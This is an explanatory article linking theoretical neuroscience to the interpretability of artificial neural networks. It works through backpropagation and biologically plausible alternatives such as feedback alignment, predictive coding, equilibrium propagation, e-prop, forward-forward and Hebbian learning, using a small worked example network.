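# Theoretical neuroscience and the interpretability of artificial neural networks: learning rules, shared methods and results

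## What are the two fields trying to explain?

Theoretical neuroscience builds mathematical models of how nervous systems represent the world, how their activity unfolds over time and how they learn. Interpretability research, a branch of artificial intelligence, tries to work out what a trained artificial neural network computes internally. Although one field studies living tissue and the other studies large tables of numbers, both study systems in which many simple elements act on one another through connections of different strengths. Those strengths come in large part from learning, so no designer wrote down what a given connection is for, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

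### A network small enough to work by hand

An artificial network consists of *units*. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight* (the strength of the connection that carries it), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's *activity*. A common function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Engineers often call units "neurons", after the brain cells that inspired them, which is awkward in a discussion that also covers brain cells.

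Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units (so called because they sit between input and output) and one output unit. Hidden unit A has weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on the two inputs, and hidden unit B has weights of −0.5 and 0.5. The output unit multiplies A's activity by 0.8 and B's by −0.4 and adds the two, with no ReLU. For the inputs 1 and 2 the arithmetic runs:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0
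- B: −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5
- output: 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

Suppose the correct answer for these inputs is 1, so the output is 0.4 too low. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until such errors become small. It is hard to work out how much each of the six weights contributed to the error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described what is now the standard method, *backpropagation*, which passes error signals back from the output towards the inputs.

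It starts from a measure of the error, here half the squared difference between output and target, which is 0.08. The error signal at the output unit is the slope of that measure with respect to the output, which is output minus target, or −0.4. A hidden unit's error signal is the output unit's signal multiplied by the weight between them, which gives −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32 for A and −0.4 × −0.4 = 0.16 for B. If ReLU had set either hidden unit to zero, that unit's error signal would also be zero. The slope for any weight is the error signal of the unit it feeds into times the activity of the unit it comes from. Each weight then moves a small step against its slope, here a tenth of the slope.

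| Connection | Old weight | Error signal × incoming activity | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.600 | −0.32 × 1 = −0.32 | 0.632 |
| Input 2 to A | 0.200 | −0.32 × 2 = −0.64 | 0.264 |
| Input 1 to B | −0.500 | 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 | −0.516 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.500 | 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 | 0.468 |
| A to output | 0.800 | −0.4 × 1.0 = −0.40 | 0.840 |
| B to output | −0.400 | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20 | −0.380 |

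With the new weights and the same inputs, A's activity is 1.16, B's is 0.42 and the output is 0.81, up from 0.6. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step over enormous numbers of examples and weights. To change the weights into A, the procedure needed the value of the weight from A to the output. A connection in a brain can presumably use only the signals at its own location, which is why Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, call exact backpropagation implausible there.

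The network with its old weights can also illustrate the terms for what happens inside a network. A *representation* is the pattern of activity with which a network or a brain area responds to an input, so this network represents the inputs 1 and 2 as activity of 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B. A *feature* is a property of the input that such activity carries. Unit B alone carries one feature, the amount by which the second input exceeds the first. Its activity is half that excess, and it is inactive when there is no excess. A and B together carry another feature, the sum of the two inputs. Whenever B is active, A's activity plus 0.4 times B's equals 0.4 times the sum. Researchers call a weighted combination of this kind a *direction* in the space of activity.

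A *circuit* is a set of connected units or features that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. For example, the path from the inputs through B to the output is a circuit that lowers the output when the second input is larger than the first. We can check this with an *intervention*. When we force B to zero, the output for the inputs 1 and 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Models of brains and dissections of networks

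Neuroscientists always had models, but Abbott recalled in *Theoretical neuroscience rising* (2008) that before theorists arrived, these were often stated only in words. A model written as equations is more specific. For example, John Hopfield's 1982 memory model is a network that stores patterns as stable states of activity, so when it is given a fragment of a pattern, its activity moves towards the whole pattern. Because the model was mathematical, physicists could analyse it with tools meant for disordered magnets, and Abbott credits the beauty of that calculation with drawing many of them into the field.

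Dayan and Abbott's textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001) divides the subject into the coding of stimuli in neural activity, the modelling of neurons and circuits, and plasticity, or how connections change during development and learning. In coding, theorists have explained the responses of cells in the retina by assuming that they convey information using as little energy as possible. In dynamics, the study of how activity changes over time, a ring of mutually connected cells accounts for an animal's sense of direction. In learning, the best-known result is that the firing of dopamine neurons tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Whittington and Dorrell, who give these examples, stress that the models leave out much of the biology, including ion channels, dendrites and the timing of individual spikes, and keep only points joined by weights,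 much like an artificial network. They think this is because few biological details restrict which algorithms a brain can use, though they describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

Machine-learning engineers originally wanted systems that predict well, whereas neuroscientists wanted to find causes. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how the two fields have recently adopted each other's aims, with neuroscientists ranking models by how well they predict recordings and some machine-learning researchers looking for mechanisms. This search for mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

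The vocabulary of features and circuits owes much to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The group spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found families of units that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Some of their methods are familiar from visual neuroscience. They looked at which photographs excited a unit most, showed it artificial curves, and rotated the image until the unit stopped responding and one tuned to a neighbouring orientation started. They also read the curve-detecting procedure off the weights and rebuilt it with weights they set by hand, which no neuroscientist can do in a brain. The rebuilt detectors closely mimicked the originals. Other units were harder to interpret, such as one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The group called such units *polysemantic*.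 They presented their claim that features are the basic elements of networks as speculation, and noted that many colleagues doubted it.

Five years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They wanted to know whether it had worked out Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the answer. Since units in language models are mostly polysemantic, they first trained a substitute network, related to the sparse autoencoder, that approximates part of the model with sparse features. In this network they traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin.

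That path was only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that, at least for this prompt, the model used an intermediate step about the state. The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside that step.

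### What each side can observe

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists several advantages of studying artificial networks rather than brains. A researcher can record every unit's activity without noise, for any number of inputs, and return later to the same unchanged units. Different laboratories can study the identical network, whereas a neuroscientist permanently loses access to a neuron when the probe is removed or the animal dies. Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so they have fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

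No instrument captures all of a brain's activity, and each misses something different. Electrodes commonly record dozens to hundreds of single neurons close to the probe (*Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*). Two-photon imaging covers wide stretches of cortex but is too slow to show the firing itself, and functional MRI covers the whole brain but can't resolve cells. The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium, pooled electrode recordings from 139 mice performing the same task to map activity across 279 brain areas (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*). No single mouse provided close to that coverage. In the 20 sessions that *Inpainting the Neural Picture* used from these data, the electrodes recorded three to seven areas at once.

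The MICrONS project came closer to what an interpretability researcher takes for granted. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes imaging the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse as it watched videos, then reconstructing the same tissue with an electron microscope. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. But the activity came from 14 separate scans, according to *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, so the neurons were not all recorded at the same time. Olah's complaint that a wiring diagram lacks the weights also mostly applies. The reconstruction distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory cells, which gives the sign of many connections, but it contains no direct measurement of their strength.

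Interpretability researchers have complete data on the networks they study, but they can still explain only part of what those networks do. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a survey, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), found that explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or units. Part of the difficulty is the number of experiments needed. *Trading places* cites a result that a complete account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of units. A network with two hidden units has four subsets that one could silence, while a network with 300 has more than 10<sup>90</sup>. Neuroscientists have had a similar but milder disappointment. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*,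 observes that a decade of great advances in recording has still not produced a theory that links neural computation to intelligent behaviour.

### Three levels of explanation

David Marr, a theorist of vision, gave both fields a way to state what they have yet to explain. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical implementation of that algorithm. For a fly's sense of heading, the problem is to keep track of which way the fly is facing by adding up its turning speed over time. In the model that theorists favour, the algorithm maintains a single bump of activity on a ring of cells, each standing for one direction, and shifts the bump around the ring as the fly turns. The implementation is a particular set of neurons and synapses in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the fly's brain. Whittington and Dorrell report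 that artificial networks trained to track position from velocity arrive at the same kind of algorithm, although physically they are nothing like a fly.

Such agreement may be limited to simple problems. The task of tracking a heading can be stated in one line, but as Whittington and Dorrell admit, nobody has a comparably exact statement for vision or language. Even an exact statement of the task does not determine the algorithm. For example, networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, use waves of different frequencies, a method a schoolchild would be unlikely to use.

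Interpretability researchers know a network's full implementation, the lowest of Marr's levels, down to every weight, but they don't know the algorithm it runs. Neuroscientists usually don't know the brain's algorithm either, and they are also missing much of its implementation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the two fields went through similar stages in their search for the right description. Neuroscientists began with single cells that responded to an oriented bar or a face, moved on to the information that many cells carry jointly, and then asked how this joint activity evolves over time. Researchers on image networks also began with single units, but found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on it. Researchers then turned to features, circuits and the geometry of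 whole populations, and those studying recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, turned to trajectories of activity. The parallel is loose, because David Sussillo and Omri Barak published their dynamical analysis of recurrent networks in 2013, before most of the unit-by-unit work on image networks, and Hu and colleagues cite it in both histories. Some researchers also still defend single-cell descriptions. Whittington and Dorrell point out that place cells and grid cells, two types of neuron that support navigation, look much alike in a standard low-dimensional summary of population activity but serve different purposes.

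### Learning, representing, computing

How a network learned, what it represents and how it computes are separate questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. In the two-input network with its old weights, raising the second input from 2 to 3 raises the sum of the inputs from 3 to 4, and anyone who can see A and B can read off that change exactly. But the output barely moves, from 0.60 to 0.56. Multiplying out the weights shows that, as long as the second input is larger, the output equals 0.68 times the first input minus 0.04 times the second. The hidden units represent the sum, but the output unit computes something else from them.

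Hu and colleagues make this distinction one of their principles, and there is an example of it in the brain. Experimenters can use activity in areas across much of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of these areas predicts how the person will categorise it.

How the network learned its weights is a separate question. The six old weights don't show whether they were set by backpropagation, by another rule or by hand. But the learning rule affects what the units come to represent. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* reported that hidden units come to represent important features of the task as a by-product of reducing the error at the output, and the single update in the table shows this on a small scale. Before the update, B was active whenever the second input exceeded the first. With its new weights of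 −0.516 and 0.468, B is active only when the second input is at least about 10 per cent larger than the first. The update changed what B detects in order to correct the output, without specifying what B should detect. A different rule, given the same example, might have changed what B detects in another way or not at all.

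## How could a brain learn without backpropagation?

Backpropagation corrected unit A in the two-input network by multiplying the output's error signal by 0.8, the weight from A to the output. A computer program can look that weight up. In a brain, it would be the strength of a synapse that A makes on another cell, and signals generally cross a synapse in one direction. For A to receive its error signal, a separate connection would have to run back from the output and match the forward connection's strength, even as that strength changed. Theorists call this the *weight transport* problem. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, finds no biological support for such exact symmetry.

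Error signals can also be positive or negative. A's was −0.32 and B's was 0.16, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. It could signal a negative error by firing below its resting rate, as dopamine neurons do, but many cortical neurons fire so little at rest that their rate can barely fall.

Another objection is that backpropagation needs two separate phases, a forward phase that computes the output and a backward phase that computes the error signals. Each weight update combines activity from the forward phase with an error signal from the backward phase, so the network has to keep the two signals apart and store the activity until the error arrives. Animals keep perceiving and acting while they learn, and nobody has found a mechanism that switches the brain between two such phases.

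*Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu et al., 2024) includes these three objections in a list of five criteria. The other two are that synapses should change using local information and that neurons should communicate in spikes. According to the paper, no one has yet found a fully plausible algorithm that can train multilayer networks. Each existing proposal removes some of the objections but not all of them.

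### Feedback through random weights

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016 to give up on copying the weights. In their *feedback alignment*, errors travel back through fixed random weights that have nothing to do with the forward ones. The updates for the weights into a hidden layer differ in one symbol:

- backpropagation: ΔW<sub>hidden</sub> = −η (Wᵀe ⊙ φ′) xᵀ
- feedback alignment: ΔW<sub>hidden</sub> = −η (Be ⊙ φ′) xᵀ

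Here x is the input, e is the output minus the target, and η is the step size. W holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output, Wᵀ is the same table of weights used in reverse, and B is the random table that replaces Wᵀ. φ′ is the slope of each unit's activation function (1 for an active ReLU unit, 0 for an inactive one), and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit.

Suppose the random feedback weights to A and B are 0.5 and 0.3. The output error of −0.4 then reaches A as −0.20 and B as −0.12. B's signal under backpropagation was 0.16, which has the opposite sign, so B moves in the wrong direction. The output still improves from 0.60 to 0.71 after one full step, compared with 0.81 under backpropagation.

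Lv and colleagues state that eᵀWBe has to be positive on average for this to work. Geometrically, the random signal must point less than 90 degrees away from the one backpropagation would send. In the example, WB is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.28, so the condition holds. If the feedback weights had been 0.3 and 0.8, WB would have been −0.08, and the changes to the hidden units would at first have made the output worse.

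Learning tends to recover from a bad draw of feedback weights, because the forward weights come to align with them. When the output is too low, the rule raises the activity of each active hidden unit in proportion to its feedback weight (A by 0.10 and B by 0.06 in the example). Each output weight then grows in proportion to the activity of its hidden unit, so the extra activity adds a small amount to the output weights in the same 5 to 3 ratio. When the output is too high, the change in activity and the weight update both reverse direction, so their product keeps its sign. Over many examples, the output weights drift towards the feedback weights, which makes the random feedback signal usable.

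Feedback alignment removes weight transport, but it still needs signed errors and a backward phase. It roughly matches backpropagation in simple, fully connected networks, but Lv and colleagues report that its performance drops notably in deeper convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. One variant, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights. Another, sign symmetry, gives each feedback weight the sign of the matching forward weight but not its size. Etter reports that sign symmetry came close to backpropagation in some tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But some mechanism would still have to keep the signs matched as the forward weights changed.

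### Letting activity settle

*Predictive coding* started as a model of vision. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and that the prediction errors travel upwards. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz adapted the idea to train networks on inputs with known targets, with the predictions running from the input towards the output.

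We fix the input units at the input and the output units at the target, and let the activity in between change. Layer i has activity z<sub>i</sub>, the layer before it predicts a value μ<sub>i</sub>, and the prediction error is ε<sub>i</sub> = z<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>. The *energy* of the network is half the sum of all the squared errors. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, write the procedure in two steps, the first of which the network repeats many times:

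- settle: z<sub>i</sub> ← z<sub>i</sub> − λ(ε<sub>i</sub> − J<sub>i</sub>ᵀε<sub>i+1</sub>)
- learn: ΔW<sub>i</sub> ∝ (ε<sub>i+1</sub> ⊙ φ′) z<sub>i</sub>ᵀ

Here λ is a small step size, and J<sub>i</sub> describes how strongly each unit in layer i affects the next layer's predictions. Settling moves a unit towards its predicted value and towards a value that would reduce the next layer's errors. Once the activity stops changing, each weight changes according to the error on one side of it and the activity on the other.

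In the two-input network, with the output fixed at 1, A settles at 1.18 rather than 1.0 and B at 0.41 rather than 0.5. The remaining errors are 0.18 at A, −0.09 at B and 0.22 at the output. Backpropagation's signals, with signs flipped to match, were 0.32, −0.16 and 0.40, so each settled error is five-ninths of its counterpart. The weights into A and B therefore change in exactly the same direction as they would under backpropagation. The output weights change in a slightly different direction because the rule multiplies the error by the settled activity instead of the original activity.

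In general, the settled errors follow the same layer-by-layer formula as backpropagation's, but use the slopes and output error of the settled state. The two gradients therefore agree closely only if settling hardly changes the activity. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) studied linear networks with skip connections, which carry a copy of one layer's activity past the next layer. In *μPC*, they proved that with suitable scaling of the weights, predictive coding computes the backpropagation gradient in these networks when they are much wider than they are deep. A width of about 32 times the depth was enough at the start of training, but at large widths and depths the agreement broke down as training went on. The networks still learned well when this happened, so closeness to backpropagation can't fully explain why the method works.

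Predictive coding lets every weight change using local signals, and it replaces the backward pass with a period in which the activity settles. In this form it doesn't solve weight transport, although people often credit it with doing so. The term J<sub>i</sub>ᵀ contains the forward weights in reverse, and A settled at 1.18 only because the output error reached it multiplied by 0.8. The errors are also still signed, and the weights can't change until the activity has settled.

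*Equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, applies to any network whose activity settles by reducing an energy E. The network first settles with only its input fixed, which gives the free state. A weak force then pulls the output towards the target, and the network settles again into the nudged state. With C as the cost of the output error and β as the strength of the nudge, the total energy is F = E + βC. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, give the gradient for any weight θ as

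∂C/∂θ ≈ (1/β) [∂F/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂F/∂θ in the free state],

and the weight moves a small step against it. For a Hopfield network, whose energy includes a term −w s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> for a connection between units i and j, this reduces to

Δw = (η/β) [s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> in the nudged state − s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> in the free state].

The connection strengthens if its two units are more active together after the nudge than before it.

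As the nudge strength β shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the exact backpropagation gradient. In the two-input network with the predictive coding energy, the true output error is 0.40. A nudge of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.34, and a nudge of 0.01 gives 0.39. Comparing a nudge towards the target with an equal nudge away from it is more accurate, giving 0.41 at a strength of 0.1. An extremely strong nudge forces the output to the target, and the network settles into the same state as in ordinary predictive coding.

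In a Hopfield network trained this way, no unit has to transmit a negative error, because the error exists only as a difference between two ordinary patterns of activity. However, each synapse has to compare activity at two different times. Hopfield networks also need equally strong connections in both directions, so they still have the weight transport problem. Kerjan and colleagues point out that in a predictive coding network the free state's term in the formula is zero, because all its prediction errors are zero. A single nudged state is then enough, unless one wants the more accurate two-sided comparison.

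### Spikes and sequences

All these rules describe a neuron's activity as one continuous number. *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), which neuroscientists first observed in experiments, works on individual spikes. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. A standard form of the rule is

- Δw = α₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt is positive,
- Δw = −α₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt is negative.

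The synapse strengthens if the sender fires just before the receiver, and so may have helped to cause the spike, and weakens if the sender fires just afterwards. The constants α set the largest change, and the constants τ set how fast the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. With a τ of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the maximum and a gap of 40 milliseconds about 14 per cent. The mechanism appears to be calcium in the receiving cell, where a large influx leads to strengthening and a moderate one to weakening.

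Lv and colleagues caution that the formula is much simpler than the biology. In living animals, the effect also depends on bursts of spikes, the synapse's position along the dendrite and neuromodulators such as dopamine. STDP is local and uses spikes, but the changes it makes do not depend on whether the network's output was right. Like other Hebbian rules, it lets a neuron learn from correlations, so the neuron can learn to detect a spike pattern that keeps recurring amid noise, but the rule does not approximate the gradient of an error.

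An error signal can be added to such a rule, and *e-prop*, which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published in 2020, does so for recurrent networks. In these networks a spike can affect the output much later. The usual training method, backpropagation through time, stores the whole sequence of activity and then works through it backwards, which no brain could plausibly do. In e-prop each synapse instead keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of how its recent input has affected the receiving unit. The update is

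Δw<sub>ji</sub> = −η Σ<sub>t</sub> L<sub>j</sub>(t) e<sub>ji</sub>(t),

where e<sub>ji</sub>(t) is the trace of the synapse from unit i to unit j at time t, and L<sub>j</sub>(t) is a learning signal for the receiving unit, made up of the current output errors multiplied by feedback weights. If the trace fades by a tenth at each step, an error that arrives five steps after the input still acts on 59 per cent of it.

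This product would be the exact gradient if L included all the later effects of a unit's spike through other units. E-prop includes only the direct effect on the current output, so it works best when those indirect effects matter little. Bellec and colleagues found that it came close to backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds. The feedback weights can be random, as in feedback alignment, so e-prop can avoid weight transport as well as the backward pass through time, but it still needs signed learning signals.

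### Two forward passes

Geoffrey Hinton's *forward-forward* algorithm (2022) sends no errors back at all. Every layer learns to tell real examples from false ones. For a classifier, a positive example could be an image combined with its correct label, and a negative example the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has a *goodness* G, usually the sum of its squared activities, which should be above a threshold θ for positive examples and below it for negative ones. The loss for a layer, as Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write it, is

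L = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻),

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness of a positive and a negative example, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Writing p for σ(G − θ), the probability the layer assigns to an example being positive, we get a simple update for the weight from an input x to a ReLU unit with activity h:

- positive example: Δw = 2η(1 − p)hx
- negative example: Δw = −2ηphx

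The first line is Hebbian learning, scaled down when the layer already classifies the example correctly, and the second is the same rule with the opposite sign. The hidden layer of the two-input network has a goodness of 1.0² + 0.5² = 1.25. With a threshold of 1 and a positive example, p is 0.56, so the weights between active inputs and active units grow. This update doesn't use the weights from A and B to the output. In a deeper network, each layer also normalises its activity before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could simply reuse the goodness the previous layer had computed.

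Forward-forward therefore avoids weight transport and backward-travelling errors. However, the network still needs negative examples, and every synapse must receive a signal indicating whether the current example is positive or negative. Forward-forward does not approximate the backpropagation gradient. Each layer reduces its own loss, and Wu and colleagues note that the combined updates are not the gradient of any single objective for the whole network.

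### How far the rules scale

Predictive coding has struggled most with deep networks. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) called scalability the field's most important open problem, and Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, described a marked loss of accuracy beyond five to seven layers. The settling formula explains much of this loss. At the start only the output layer has an error, which moves back one layer per step and is multiplied by λ each time. With a λ of 0.1, the first signal to arrive ten layers back is ten billion times weaker than at the output.

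Innocenti and colleagues nevertheless trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling the weights according to width and depth. These networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, within five passes through the data. Mohammadi and Ororbia dispute how much the middle layers contributed, because the networks had skip connections, which can carry the input past layers that have barely changed. When they measured errors in a 64-layer network of this kind, the output error took thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers.

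Their own networks have no skip connections in the forward direction, so the input can only reach the output through every layer. They added "error highways", fixed random connections that carry the output error directly to hidden layers at every settling step, much as direct feedback alignment does. Their test accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, were:

| Layers | Standard predictive coding | With error highways | Backpropagation |
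|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| 16 | 35.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| 32 | 13.4 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

The highways clearly repair the signal. Accuracy fell back to near chance when Mohammadi and Ororbia reduced the highways' strength towards zero in a 64-layer network. The narrow win over backpropagation at 128 layers is less impressive, because backpropagation also does badly in very deep networks without skip connections, and it still won on the harder Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, by 85.6 per cent to 82.1. No deep network in the table beats the four-layer ones, and the digits are too easy to show whether predictive coding can make good use of 128 layers.

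Other fixes give up some of the locality that made the method attractive. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) adjusts the errors instead of the activities during settling. The output signal then reaches every layer in a single backward pass without decaying, but the errors can grow uncontrollably unless the procedure limits their size. Mohammadi and Ororbia object that the underlying technique relies on non-local information. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) keeps the updates local by learning direct feedback connections from the output to every hidden layer, but it tested networks of at most nine layers.

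The best result on realistic images comes from combining predictive coding with equilibrium propagation. Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 13.23 per cent of test images, compared with 12.2 per cent for the same network trained with backpropagation. They believe this is the first demonstration of either method at that scale. On a reduced version of ImageNet, nudging the output towards the target worked much better than fixing part or all of it there. This fits the theory, because nudging is the variant whose updates approach the backpropagation gradient. The result is limited as evidence about brains because the best version compares two nudged states, one of them pulled away from the right answer, and the simulation uses the forward weights in reverse.

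Forward-forward does without that gradient, and this has made it less accurate. Hinton's original version reached about 59 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built a much stronger version and compared it on real images with backpropagation in the same network under the same training recipe. The stronger version scored 91.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 93.7 for backpropagation, and 67.3 against 73.2 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

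The growing gap is the opposite of what artificial data had suggested. When Chen used another network to generate the labels, forward-forward went from slightly behind backpropagation with five classes to two percentage points ahead with fifty. Chen attributes the difference to real classes becoming harder to tell apart as more are added, whereas adding artificial classes mostly adds outputs. CIFAR-100 allows a rough check because its images have both twenty broad labels and a hundred fine ones. The gap was 8.0 points with the broad labels and 11.4 with the fine ones, but the networks had not finished training, so this is only weak evidence about the cause.

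On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset with larger images, Chen's network reached 49.4 per cent. Chen describes this as a ceiling for forward-forward on real data and compares it with 75.6 per cent for a network that backpropagation had trained without labels. But that network had a different architecture, and Chen also lists a concurrent forward-forward variant that reached 73.0 per cent on the same subset, so the 49.4 per cent looks more like a limit of one design than of forward-forward itself. The practical case for forward-forward also weakened. It can avoid storing every layer's activity, but on an 8-gigabyte graphics card ordinary backpropagation with smaller batches used about half the memory and ran faster.

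Wu and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. First, all layers learn at once, so each has to adapt to inputs that keep changing, and the error can level off above the best achievable value. Second, different inputs produce increasingly similar activity with depth, so later layers have less information to tell them apart. The first argument gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the error must stay that high, and its guarantees hold only while the weights remain near their starting values. Chen's interpretation, which is compatible with this argument, is that many improvements to forward-forward, such as giving every layer richer information about the labels, may partly replace the signals that backpropagation sends between layers. Chen has not tested this causally.

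### Teaching signals in dendrites

Theorists long speculated about whether the brain sends error signals to individual neurons. Dopamine and other neuromodulators reach large groups of neurons, so they can signal that an action went well but not which neurons contributed to it. Many theorists looked instead to the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Etter describes how sensory and contextual inputs can arrive on different branches of cortical pyramidal cells. One type of inhibitory cell suppresses the branches farthest from the cell body, and a second type can silence the first, briefly allowing activity in those branches to change the synapses. This arrangement could let a neuron receive feedback while still responding to its ordinary input, without a separate backward phase.

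Researchers in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT looked for such feedback in mice and published their results in *Nature* in February 2026. In earlier work, nobody knew which way a given neuron should change to improve an animal's behaviour. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the team solved this problem with a brain-computer interface. They connected eight to ten cortical neurons to a visual display and gave the mouse a sugary reward when one group of these neurons became more active and the other less active. The mice learned the task within a week, while the researchers used a microscope to track activity in the dendrites and cell bodies of these neurons.

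The two groups received opposing signals at their dendrites as the mice learned. A single broadcast reward signal can't easily explain this, since it would have reached both groups alike. When the researchers interfered with the dendrites to suppress the signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

The result answers part of the objection about signed errors, because it suggests that the cortex can signal some neurons to be more active and others to be less active. It does not show that the cortex computes these signals by backpropagation, since feedback alignment and predictive coding would also send different signals to different neurons. To tell the rules apart, experimenters would need to know how the size of each signal relates to the neuron's effect on the outcome, and whether the feedback connections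 match the forward ones. The chosen neurons also controlled the display directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones. It is still unknown how a neuron several synapses away from the behaviour might get a useful signal, which is the problem backpropagation solves in artificial networks.

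## What do Hebbian and information-maximising rules learn?

A neuron that learns only from the statistics of its input needs no error signal. Several rules for learning this way are simple enough that theorists can derive in advance what the neuron will learn.

### From Hebb's rule to the first principal component

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the cell on one side of it repeatedly helps to fire the cell on the other. For a model neuron whose output y is the weighted sum of its inputs x, the usual formula is

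Δw = η y x,

where w is the list of the neuron's weights and η is the step size. The trouble is that the weights never stop growing. For small steps, the squared length of w changes by 2ηy² each time, which is never negative.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that average zero, each with a variance of 2, and a covariance of 1 between them. Their covariance matrix is C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Averaged over many inputs, Hebb's rule changes w by ηCw. Multiplying by C triples vectors along (1, 1) and leaves vectors along (1, −1) unchanged. If w starts at (1, 0) and η is 0.1, ten average steps take it to about (8.2, 5.6), which is almost ten times as long and most of the way towards the direction of (1, 1). Hebb's rule therefore selects a direction but doesn't limit the length of w.

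Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, supplied the limit. He started from a version that rescales the weights to length one after every Hebbian step, and showed that for small steps this is nearly the same as

Δw = η y (x − y w).

The new term, −ηy²w, makes the weights decay, faster when the neuron responds more strongly. With η = 0.1, w at (1, 0) and an input of (2, 1), the output is 2. Hebb's rule would add (0.4, 0.2) to the weights, whereas Oja's adds (0, 0.2). The rule is local, because each synapse uses only its own input, its own strength and the output of the neuron it feeds.

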